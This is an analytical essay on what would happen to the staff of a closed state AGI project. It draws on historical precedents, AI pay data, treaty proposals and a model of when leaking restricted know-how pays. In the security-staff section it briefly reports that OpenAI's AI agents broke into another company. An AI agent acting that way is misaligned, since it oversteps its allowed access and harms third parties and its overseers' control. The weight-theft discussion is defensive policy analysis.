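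Crypto Museum's *Engineering Research Associates* explains that ERA, which the public knew for its computers and magnetic drum memories, was also a major supplier of codebreaking equipment to the National Security Agency and its predecessor. The engineers were no longer on the Navy's payroll, but they still did its work. They also had a commercial reason to keep the Navy's secrets, since a careless contractor could lose its main customer.

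Their general skills did reach the market. ERA later produced commercial versions of machines it had built for the government, according to Computer History Museum's *Engineering Research Associates (ERA)*. This was normal for the period. *Creating the Computer*, a history of the industry's origins, describes the first commercial computers as direct copies or adaptations of machines developed for military users. Commercial sales were possible because the most sensitive information, such as whose messages the Navy was reading, could be separated from the machines.

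### The same engineers move again

Remington Rand, a large office-machine company, bought ERA in 1952 and later became part of Sperry Rand. The St Paul engineers were unhappy there. The parent company gave its computer division little research money, the Minnesota group had a bitter rivalry with another in Pennsylvania, and Norris was demoted. In 1957 he left with the computer designer Seymour Cray and several others to found Control Data Corporation (MN Computing History, *Control Data Corporation*). By September it had 12 employees, almost all engineers hoping to sell their design services (Hall, 2014, *A little Minnesota history shows how support for education and new ideas*).

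The new company nearly failed. Its 20 most senior employees took a 50 per cent pay cut, so higher pay is a poor explanation for their move. Cray's 1604, a computer that used transistors instead of vacuum tubes and sold for $1.25 million, rescued the company. Time's *Corporations* reports that Sperry Rand sued, claiming that Norris and his colleagues were using its trade secrets, and asked a court to stop them from profiting further from know-how they had acquired before they left.

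The allegation came from a competitor and does not prove that anyone took a secret. It also concerned Sperry Rand's commercial secrets, not the Navy's codes. Still, some of the same people had changed employers in 1946 with the Navy's active help, and when they did so again in 1957 they ended up in court. Their 1946 company was going to work for the Navy, their old employer, while their 1957 company was going to compete with Sperry Rand, so skills that had been useful to both sides became a source of dispute. It must have been hard to tell which of Cray's ideas about computers belonged to Sperry Rand and which came from his general skill at designing them.

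### Japan closes an AI programme

Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that would reason by logic and perform many steps at once. Its research centre in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), borrowed much of its staff from Japanese companies. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

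The main project finished in 1992. A two-year follow-on then adapted its software for computers that people could buy. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project*, describes one result, a version of the project's programming language that ran on ordinary Unix machines. ICOT (1994) told a British official in a letter that it expected to finish this work in March 1995, after which it would stop all research and close the centre. The extension had a limited task and an end date, though it could still be a sign that people were reluctant to end the project.

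The staff had less reason than most to fear that date, because engineers on loan know from the first day that they have an employer to return to. It is harder to establish how many went back and whether their companies made much use of what they had learned. An observer who worked alongside them wrote in ICOT's evaluation report that the project had helped train a generation of computer scientists. He also thought it had brought engineers from different companies into contact in a way that was unusual in Japan in the early 1980s.

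This is the only AI programme among these cases. Its closure is an encouraging precedent, but it offers almost no evidence about keeping secrets. ICOT had an agreement with the British government to bring British researchers to Tokyo, and spreading its technology was a stated aim of its last two years, so the programme was working as intended when its engineers took their knowledge back to rival companies. A state AGI project with guarded buildings and constant monitoring would be designed to prevent that. If companies lent researchers to the project, those researchers could still have jobs to return to, but the same companies would also be the ones most interested in what they had learned.

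### Young industries and direct competitors

In 1946 there was no private market for atomic bombs and hardly any for computers. Civilian employers valued the experts' general skills but had little use for the most dangerous things they knew. The know-how premium, the extra an employer would pay for restricted know-how, was therefore close to zero in most of the jobs they took. The scientists may have kept the secrets out of honour or fear of the law, but these cases can't show that either would have been enough if a lawful employer had wanted the same secrets.

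AI researchers leaving a state project would be more like the engineers who left Sperry Rand, since they would probably join companies building the same kind of system. Separating the sensitive part from the rest would be harder than it was for ERA, because the same method may make a model both dangerous and marketable. How much this matters still depends on how much the staff know that the companies don't.

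Groves and the Navy were also trying to preserve a capability, whereas a government that closed an AGI project to slow AI down might be glad to see the staff disperse, except that it would worry about where they went. It would still need some of them to guard or destroy the model weights, keep the records, and advise on whether another country was continuing in secret. In 1946 the Bikini tests took so many of the laboratory's bomb-assembly specialists overseas that almost no one trained for the job remained at home, even though the laboratory had more than a thousand employees. The few people a closing AI project most needed would probably be among those with the best outside offers, and the government would have to match those offers for work with no career prospects.

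## Who on a state AI project would find private work easily?

AI companies are hiring quickly and paying very well, but mostly within a narrow group of people. A state AGI project would employ some of that group and many others, so its staff would have very unequal job prospects when it closed.

### What companies pay

The best evidence on pay comes from accounts that two companies prepared for investors. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 staff, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Fore's *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the awards at 46 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, compared with about 15 per cent at Google before it went public.

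Anthropic published its financial figures in October 2026 to prepare for its stock-market listing. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel between July and September, or about $322,000 for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. Nearly two-thirds of that was stock. The rest, which covers salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, is equivalent to about $460,000 per employee over a full year. Recent hires may be getting more than the total suggests. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) explains that Anthropic will not start counting the cost of restricted shares, which staff mostly earn over four years, until it lists.

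A few huge awards can raise an average, and these averages combine researchers with salespeople and lawyers, so salary ranges are a better guide to what an engineer could expect. Anthropic's base salaries for staff software engineers run from $350,000 to $850,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. "Staff" is a senior grade at American technology companies, so a junior engineer would normally earn less.

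Leading researchers earn far more, but their pay is hard to verify. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), a former frontier-lab engineer who writes as jhallard guesses that a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. Newser repeats reports that Meta offered a handful of people hundreds of millions of dollars. There is stronger evidence for its report that Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, which responded with one-time bonuses worth millions.

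Most American civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year. A research engineer paid at that level could probably double her pay by leaving a state project, so she would have no financial reason to defend it. A project that hired through contractors might pay more.

Programmers outside this small group face a much weaker market. Fortune (2026) reported in June that technology companies had laid off more than 142,000 people that year, and that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 20 per cent from its 2024 peak. A 24-year-old whose only job had been on a secret project might have to look for work in that market.

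### How many employers are there?

Very few companies build the most capable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists six in the top tier of a leaderboard on which people compare models' answers: Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The last two are Chinese, so an American researcher has four at home. Companies outside the top tier need similar skills. In mid-November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* covered new models from two others, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab.

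Four main employers could be enough, because they compete for the same people and California law generally lets staff join a rival. They have also been growing fast enough to hire the staff of a small project. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), an average of about 200 a month. Aschenbrenner's few hundred core researchers would equal one or two months of Anthropic's growth, although many of its recruits were presumably not researchers. Several thousand support staff would be much harder to place.

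About 70 per cent of people who earned AI doctorates in 2022 took jobs in industry, up from about 40 per cent in 2011, according to the Computing Research Association's survey of North American universities. Companies are therefore used to hiring people without commercial experience, but dismissed project staff would compete with each year's graduates.

### Could a government run a laboratory without its staff?

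In a 2026 argument about nationalisation and how replaceable AI researchers are, jhallard imagines the government forcing a laboratory to remove safeguards from a model. Three or four important people resign within a month, probably starting with senior safety researchers, who have strong convictions and enough money to quit. Managers then have to reorganise teams around people who don't know the systems. Investors get nervous, the share price falls and the staff who came for the money leave too. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind, while competitors hire the people who left.

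It is a thought experiment by someone with inside experience, and it depends on those competitors still having money to spend. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, argues the opposite, that a nationalised laboratory should pay staff much as the civil service does and that those who dislike this can leave. But the proposal is for a case in which investors have turned against the companies, when staff would have fewer places to go and might well accept a government salary.

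The disagreement is therefore partly about the state of the market, but it is also about talent. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) had already sided with the sceptics on talent, calling workforce the biggest hurdle for government-run AI. Meta's experience complicates both positions. It hired top researchers from its rivals but, according to jhallard, still failed to catch up. He attributes this partly to how well particular groups of people work together. If he is right, a researcher who was indispensable in her old team may be worth less to a new employer unless it also hires her colleagues.

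Pay would also affect who joined the project. If a government offered $180,000 for work that paid several times that in industry, it would attract some people who believed in the mission and some who had no better offer. So when the project closed, its staff might have worse private job prospects than industry averages suggest.

### Who would find work, and how quickly?

Nobody has data on how long the staff of a closed AGI project would take to find work. The times given here for each group are guesses, based on the hiring figures and on how secrecy would affect a job application.

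Senior researchers would find private work most easily. Their main skill is judging which experiments deserve scarce computing power and working out why a training run has gone wrong, which every frontier company needs. A researcher could not show anyone her recent results, but former colleagues at the companies could vouch for her earlier work, and she might have an offer within a few weeks. Her advantage would fade with time, though, because after five years on the project she would have no recent publications and interviewers could not easily tell whether she had kept up.

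Research engineers build and run the software that trains models, and most of their skills are general. They could not bring samples of their code to an interview, but they could solve a problem in front of the interviewer, which many technology companies already ask candidates to do. One to three months seems a reasonable estimate for their job search. Junior engineers and those with mainly agency-specific skills might need longer.

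For chip and data-centre staff, location may matter more than secrecy. Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), so a great many machines will need people to install and maintain them. An electrician or cooling engineer can describe her skills without mentioning what the computers were for. She could probably find work in a month or two if she were willing to move, or keep her job if a company took over the site. If the site were remote and then shut down, a technician with a family and a mortgage nearby could be out of work for much longer. Chip designers could move more easily but would have less work to show employers, because their designs might be secret.

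Security staff would have mixed prospects. Specialists in protecting model weights should be in demand, since AI companies have had security failures. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 and moved work into more secure systems after its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into another company. Compliance officers who mainly knew one agency's classification rules would have less to offer an AI company. They could try other agencies and defence contractors, which value a security clearance, but Americans who leave cleared work generally have about two years before they need a new investigation. A job search might take one to six months.

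Programme managers might find it harder to get private work than their seniority suggests. They can run budgets, suppliers and schedules, which is useful anywhere, but much of their experience is with government procurement. A manager could not tell an employer what her team had built, and the employer might assume that the government closed the project because it had failed. A job search of three to nine months is plausible, and many managers would probably do better to look for another government post.

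Foreign nationals could face the most urgent deadline for finding a new job, even if they have excellent skills. Few would do classified work on an American project, because security clearances normally require citizenship, but contractors and universities might employ many on its unclassified work. US rules have generally given holders of the H-1B visa, a common work permit for skilled foreigners, up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. A company might want to hire such a researcher but not finish the paperwork in time. If the government also had to approve her CV, a slow review could use up most of the 60 days.

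### Will companies still want human researchers?

AI companies say they already use AI for much of the work that dismissed staff would hope to do. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share was under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic counts work that Claude leads under human supervision, so it is not claiming that a quarter of its research happens without people. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is a reason for caution about both figures.

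OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

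Research as a whole has sped up much less than coding. The average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). But METR, an independent evaluation group, examined the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was developing its AI only about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

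Even that estimate is rough. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so development may not have doubled in speed. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI and found that the models mostly assist researchers rather than replace them. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of the analysis.

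Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, helps explain why research progress can lag behind code output. When one part of a job speeds up, the time the other parts take limits how much sooner the whole job finishes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days of human work, and agents can do 80 days' worth of it ten times faster. The project then takes 28 days, 20 of human work and eight of agent work, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agents worked instantly, it would still take 20 days.

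This could affect researchers' job prospects in two opposite ways. Each project now needs only a fifth as much human work, so a company would need fewer researchers unless it ran at least five times as many projects, which it might not have the computing power to do. But the remaining 20 days of human work limit how fast each project can finish, so the company would gain a lot from hiring someone who made better decisions in that time, and might pay her more than before. The Decoder describes both possibilities in Anthropic's forecasts: a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more, while human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

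So far the companies have kept hiring. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170 per cent in the year to September 2026, and by the end of that year Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of contributions to its code. But Financial Express also reports that revenue grew by about 1,200 per cent over the same period. A company growing that fast can automate a lot of work and still need more people, but it might stop hiring if sales levelled off.

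Within the laboratories, engineers seem more exposed to automation than the people who direct research. Several OpenAI teams held sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning still made up very little of the agents' output. A research engineer leaving a state project might therefore find fewer openings, while a senior colleague who directed research might get better offers than before.

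The senior colleague's advantage may not last either. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when a state project on Aschenbrenner's timetable might barely have started. The project's staff would judge their job prospects when they joined, but the market could change before they left. If companies had by then automated most of the work of directing research as well, few employers might still need the skills of even the best researchers.

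## Would the private jobs survive the end of the project?

All of those job-search estimates assume that companies would still be doing frontier research when the project closed. They might not be, depending on why it closed. The government could run out of money for the project or hand it to companies. It could also sign an international agreement that halts frontier research everywhere. Or the project could succeed, and AI could take over most of the research. A research engineer might have several offers after a budget cut but none in her field after an international halt.

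The table gives a rough judgement, based on reasoning, of how each ending would affect the staff and restraint. Restraint here means any decision to slow, limit or stop frontier development.

| How the project ends | Jobs left for its staff | Risk that grows most | Restraint achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government cuts the funding, companies continue | Frontier and applied jobs at companies | Secrets move to new employers at home | Only the government stops |
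| Companies take the project over | Mostly the same jobs under a new employer | Secrets leak to companies left out of the deal | None |
| An agreement halts frontier research everywhere | Applied AI, existing services, safety and inspection work | Staff fight the halt; a few may listen to foreign buyers | Frontier research stops wherever governments enforce the ban |
| The project succeeds and AI does most research | Some supervision and maintenance, little research | Someone steals or sells the system itself | None, unless governments also agree to limits |

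### When companies carry on

For the staff, a budget cut is probably the best way for the project to end, but it does little to slow AI down. Suppose the project does a fifth of the country's frontier research. If its researchers all join companies, and the companies buy its data centre, almost all of that research can resume under new owners. This would satisfy a government that only wanted to save money, but it would delay the technology only by the few months the move took.

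If the government handed the whole project to a company, many staff might keep doing much the same jobs for a new employer. Britain did something similar in 2001, when it moved about three-quarters of the staff of its defence research agency into a company called QinetiQ and kept the most sensitive work in a smaller government laboratory. The officials who supervised an AGI project would have more reason than its researchers to oppose a handover, because the new owner would need fewer of these officials. Companies left out of the deal would want to hire the researchers to catch up.

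### A state project could close the private laboratories first

Private frontier laboratories might have stopped work long before the project ended. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of all AGI development, without arguing for or against the idea. It explains that the government might do this without nationalising any company, by using the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, and control how suppliers distribute materials, services and facilities. If the government used these powers to take most of the specialised chips, other laboratories would be unable to train frontier models, even though it would still be legal. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a possible "de-facto ban". She says a literal reading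 of the Act seems to allow it, but its feasibility is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Staff would then have no other frontier employer while the project lasted. Companies could keep selling products based on their existing models, so an engineer could leave to work on those, but a researcher who wanted to train the next generation would have to stay. Her prospects after closure would depend on what the government did with the chips. If it released them, companies would have to rebuild their research teams and would probably hire eagerly, though perhaps after a delay. They would also be years behind the project, so they would be unusually interested in what its former staff knew.

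Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving technical staff a way to trigger an emergency pause. She also wants the project's leaders to stay willing to abandon the race to AGI if they find that nobody can build it safely. But stopping would achieve little if the chips then went to companies that carried on, so the government would probably have to keep them. Staff who triggered a pause could therefore leave themselves with no frontier work anywhere. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority to reject new training runs. This might help if the board's members did not depend on the project for their income.

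### Why restraint and frontier jobs conflict

Private companies can most easily absorb the unemployed experts when the government has restrained very little. If private frontier laboratories stay open, staff dismissed from the state project can find similar work there, but the research continues. If the government restrains the whole industry, companies stop hiring frontier researchers on the day the state project closes and may start dismissing their own.

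How much this matters depends on what work the rules still allow. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt that might last for decades. Their draft prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations, so companies could not repeat even those runs.

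A limit on computation would not be enough by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years, a fall by a factor of 3^5, or 243. That is below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training runs, and the restriction on research would do the most damage to the staff's job prospects.

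The restriction is in Article VIII. It covers four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or cut the computation it needs;
- methods for training AI outside monitored sites, or for evading the limits on computation;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned, and researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Governments would have to prevent banned research and could not help others do it by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Many atomic scientists returned to universities in 1945, but an AI researcher who did the same might be unable to teach her speciality or publish in it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement may leave experts unemployed.

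### Who could do the permitted work?

Article VIII permits and encourages research on specific applications, as long as it does not advance general abilities. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. Companies could also keep running existing services, such as the current versions of ChatGPT, and factories could keep making AI chips, though the treaty's governing council could cap annual production.

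Research engineers would probably adapt best. An engineer who has kept large training runs stable can also keep a service running for customers, or train a smaller model to predict how proteins fold. Senior researchers would have a harder time, because they are best at making general-purpose AI more capable, which is the work the treaty is mainly meant to stop. A drug company might still hire them for their general ability, but it would expect them to learn some biology.

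Some researchers could move into alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. This work is not among Article VIII's four categories, and the halt would create a need for it, because one condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions is a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems. But some alignment methods also make general-purpose models more useful, so the technical body would have to decide which methods researchers could pursue.

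Chip designers would have good prospects after a budget cut but poor ones under this treaty, since half of its restricted categories concern hardware. They could still design phone chips, or work on the tamper-resistant devices that the treaty's inspectors would want inside AI chips. Data-centre technicians would lose less, because the treaty would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities, where somebody would have to maintain them. Security staff might find work as inspectors.

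It would be hard to tell in advance which work was permitted and which was restricted. Suppose a former project researcher finds a better way to train a model that reads hospital scans, and the same method turns out to make general-purpose models much cheaper to train. Work that was legal when she started may become restricted within days. A cautious hospital supplier might prefer to hire someone less likely to make that discovery. The treaty would also let inspectors interview people with her background and monitor their employment, which could put off some employers.

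### Could other industries take everyone?

Applied AI, software and finance might absorb everyone who lost a frontier job, and the small number of frontier researchers partly supports this. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employed about 5,000 technical researchers in 2025. They added up the contributors named on six major models, 2,708 in all, and allowed for companies that publish no names. The companies have grown since, but even 20,000 people would be a tiny addition to the world's roughly 47 million professional software developers.

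There would also be plenty of useful work. Semafor's columnist argued in July 2026 that, with enough data centres, current AI could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped immediately. An investor's forecast, *Financial Costs of an AI Pause?* (2026), predicts that a pause would slow robotics only a little, because most of the remaining engineering is ordinary and robotics firms would no longer have to compete with AI training for resources. Finance already draws on similar skills, and DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund.

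Pay is a more serious problem. The same investor's median estimate is a fall of 34 to 69 per cent in AI-related parts of the stock market during a pause. At Anthropic, where stock makes up nearly two-thirds of spending on staff, a fall of that size would cut the average pay package by about 22 to 44 per cent if it kept the same staff and gave them the same number of shares. A frontier laboratory's shares could easily fall further than the sector's, since investors value it partly for models it has not yet built.

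Anyone the company hired might still earn more than the state paid. But if thousands of other applicants pushed offers down to $150,000, an engineer earning $180,000 from the government would lose $30,000 a year by leaving, which would give her a new financial reason to keep the project open. People already working at the companies would take much larger pay cuts and might oppose the halt more fiercely than the state's own staff.

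Timing could make things worse. A reader of the *Financial Costs of an AI Pause?* forecast pointed out that investors can move money between industries faster than the workforce can adjust. Drug companies and trading firms might eventually want several thousand more AI specialists, but they would not all be hiring at the same time. Staff from a secret project would also be competing with company researchers who had recent public work to show. Junior staff in particular could not count on finding work at software companies, given the lay-offs and the fall in jobs for young developers.

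Some researchers would also find a well-paid applied job a poor substitute, because they want to build the most capable AI. Control Data's senior engineers made a similar choice when they took half pay. Scher and colleagues think that most AI researchers want to be law-abiding and gainfully employed, which is probably true. But if only 2 per cent of 5,000 researchers felt strongly enough to look for a laboratory outside the treaty, that would be 100 people, about half the 199 authors listed on DeepSeek's paper for its V3 model. The researchers who left would still need chips, which the treaty would make hard to get.

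Nobody has good evidence on how frontier researchers would fare after a halt. Those who have left AI laboratories voluntarily are a misleading guide, because they chose when to leave and were not competing with all their former colleagues. A better comparison might be the physicists who lost their jobs in 1993, when Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas. They had general mathematical skills but wanted to do work that needed one very expensive machine. Useful evidence would include how long each of them was out of work, what they earned five years later and how many left physics. Economists could also ask current AI researchers to choose between hypothetical jobs that differ in pay and access to frontier models, to estimate roughly how much income they would give up to stay at the frontier. Employers in applied AI would have to say how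 many people they could hire in a single year, and at what salary.

### Plan A keeps more of the jobs by allowing more research

A slowdown would be easier on the staff than a halt. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look*. They recommend the plan but do not predict it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the authors give something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance.

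*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains that existing companies would continue to train new models in monitored data centres. The two governments would limit the models' abilities and raise the limit together until the mid-2030s, when they would pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Frontier jobs would therefore survive for several years. The scenario includes a shutdown of large-scale AI research in 2029, but it lasts only about six months, and a rich company could keep paying its researchers for that long.

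Plan A would also make those jobs less important for doing frontier research. It calls for companies to publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, while keeping the model weights secure. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and get the same access to frontier development as a company's own researchers. Someone who had lost a post on a state project could then do frontier research without a job at a frontier laboratory, if she found a sponsor to pay for the computing time.

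On the other hand, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, argues that algorithms are AI companies' main advantage over their competitors, and that publishing them would remove the incentive to race for better ones. Companies would presumably also stop paying enormous sums to the people who find them. Restricted know-how would lose some, but not all, of its value too. The supplement gives a very rough guess that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under its proposal. Much of the rest might be things like large training datasets, which are harder to pass on.

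MIRI's team and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about which danger is greater. Scher and colleagues doubt that a few years would be enough to solve alignment, and think that continued research on algorithms would undermine any limit on computing. *Introducing Plan A* replies that a long halt would probably collapse, as several arms-control treaties have, and that a country that had hidden even 1.5 per cent of its chips could eventually build dangerous AI in secret. If a halt collapsed after ten years, the former staff would be in demand again, though their skills would be a decade out of date.

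### When AI does the research

Slowing down would not save the jobs permanently. In Plan A's scenario, AIs can do most white-collar work by the mid-2030s, and 8 per cent of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037. The government pays every citizen a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and rises to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for an extreme fall in prices. Plan A describes a future meant to go well, and these figures are not a forecast of what a dismissed researcher would receive.

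A state project that succeeded could bring the same change sooner, and without a dividend. AI researchers might be among the first affected. Kokotajlo complained to Rodriguez that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be better for the world if they automated them last. His median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. For a while, former staff might do better in fields where AI had spread more slowly, such as running a hospital's computer systems, than in research. The project would still need people to supervise the AI, check its work and maintain the data centres.

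Success would not restrain anything either, unless governments also agreed to limit how they used the result. The security problem would depend more on what former staff could copy than on what they had learned. A foreign government would have little need for the researchers who trained the model if it could get the weights, but it might pay a great deal to a technician who still had access to the machines that stored them.

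## Would staff take restricted know-how to private companies?

The model weights would be the most valuable thing a former employee could bring to a new job, but few employees would have the chance to copy them. Most of what staff took to private companies would be knowledge in their heads. They could use much of it without telling anyone a secret, so the government and the new employer might never notice.

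### What can leave with a person

The table sorts the project's knowledge by how easily someone could detect it leaving and how useful it would be away from the project's computers. The ratings are judgements based on reasoning.

| What leaves | How it leaves | Chance of detection | Use without the project's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A very large copied file | High, if the project limits and logs transfers | High, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it |
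| Written designs, such as code and training plans | Files, photographs or paper | Moderate, if someone checks the logs | Depends on the new employer's own machines |
| Algorithmic ideas | Memory | Low | High, if the idea saves computing power |
| Knowledge of which approaches failed | Memory | Very low | High for a company planning similar experiments |
| Tacit knowledge | Practised skill | Almost none | High at a company with a similar data centre, low elsewhere |

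Model weights can take up terabytes, but copying them would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). If the project limited each account to sending out 10 gigabytes a day, a two-terabyte model would take one account 200 days to send. The project could also keep most staff away from the weights. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect weights, told AI Frontiers that most laboratory work does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. An established American company would find it awkward to sell a model that behaved just like the government's, but it could privately use a stolen copy to help train its own.

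Written designs are much smaller, and a person can photograph a page. Logs may show that someone copied a file, but staff copy files for good reasons every day.

An algorithmic idea may fit in a few sentences. Suppose the project finds a way to train the same model with 20 per cent less computation. A researcher could explain it in ten minutes, and a company that spends $500 million on a training run would save $100 million. A laboratory with few chips might want the idea even more.

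Knowledge of failed experiments is valuable too. If a company is considering ten approaches that cost $5 million each to test, and a new recruit knows that six of them don't work, she can save it $30 million by arguing for the other four. She doesn't have to mention the project, and her colleagues may think she just has good judgement.

Tacit knowledge is the hardest kind of know-how to separate from the person who has it. An engineer who has spent three years keeping 100,000 chips working together may recognise a failing part from a slight oddity in the training results. She can't leave that skill behind when she changes jobs. It would be of little use to a start-up with 50 chips, but very useful to the few companies with enormous data centres, which are also the most likely to hire her.

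### When would carrying secrets pay?

The following simple model, which does not come from a published study, only sets out the trade-off facing a researcher who is deciding whether to break a promise of secrecy. After leaving the project, she can lawfully earn W at a company. If she brings restricted know-how, the company adds a know-how premium of P. Investigators catch her with probability q, and she then loses her whole new salary, including the premium, and pays a penalty F. She would also feel guilty about breaking the promise, and M is the amount of money that would just make up for that guilt. All the sums cover the same period.

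If she keeps the secrets, she earns W. If she carries them, she can expect (1 − q)(W + P) − qF − M. Carrying them pays only if

P > (q(W + F) + M) / (1 − q)

Suppose first that she would lose only her job if caught and feels no guilt, so F and M are zero. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the premium has to exceed one-ninth of her lawful pay. That is about $67 for someone earning $600 a year, roughly what many Russian weapons scientists earned in the late 1990s, and about $111,000 for an AI researcher earning $1 million. If the chance of detection rises to four in ten, the AI researcher's threshold rises to about $667,000.

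Good lawful pay therefore gives people more to lose. But the companies that can pay an AI researcher $1 million could also use the project's methods, so commercial demand raises the premium as well. A company that expected to save $30 million by avoiding failed experiments could give the researcher 1 per cent of that, or $300,000. That would be enough to tempt her at the lower chance of detection but not at the higher one.

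With F and M at zero, the threshold is a fixed share of pay, about 11 per cent when q is 0.1. If the premium grows in proportion to salary, higher salaries give no extra protection. Better detection helps more, because raising q from 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies the threshold by six. But detection is weakest for knowledge people carry in memory. If q is only 0.01, the researcher on $1 million would break even at about $10,000, and her honesty would depend almost entirely on M and her fear of the penalty.

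Real choices would be more complicated. No company would write the premium into a contract, but it might offer faster promotion or more shares instead. Someone caught after three years would keep most of what she had earned by then. A cautious person might refuse the risk even if she stood to gain on average.

The model also leaves out unintended reuse, which may be the most common kind. A researcher who avoids a dead end because she remembers it from the project may not realise that she is using a secret. She hasn't weighed a premium against a penalty, so changing either would have little effect on her. Even honest researchers can spread know-how this way, and they have more opportunities to do so the more they work in the same field.

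### What American law forbids

Classification would cover most of the project's own work. The US government can classify information it owns, produces or controls if disclosure would damage national security, and the duty of secrecy continues after an employee leaves. Deliberately passing national defence information to someone who has no right to it is punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the recipient used the information, but they must prove that someone disclosed it, which is difficult if the disclosure was a spoken remark at work.

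Nuclear data falls under a stricter rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", as lawyers call it, meaning secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who thought of it has never seen a government document. The government relied on this rule in 1979 to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about hydrogen bombs. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the courts never settled whether the rule is constitutional.

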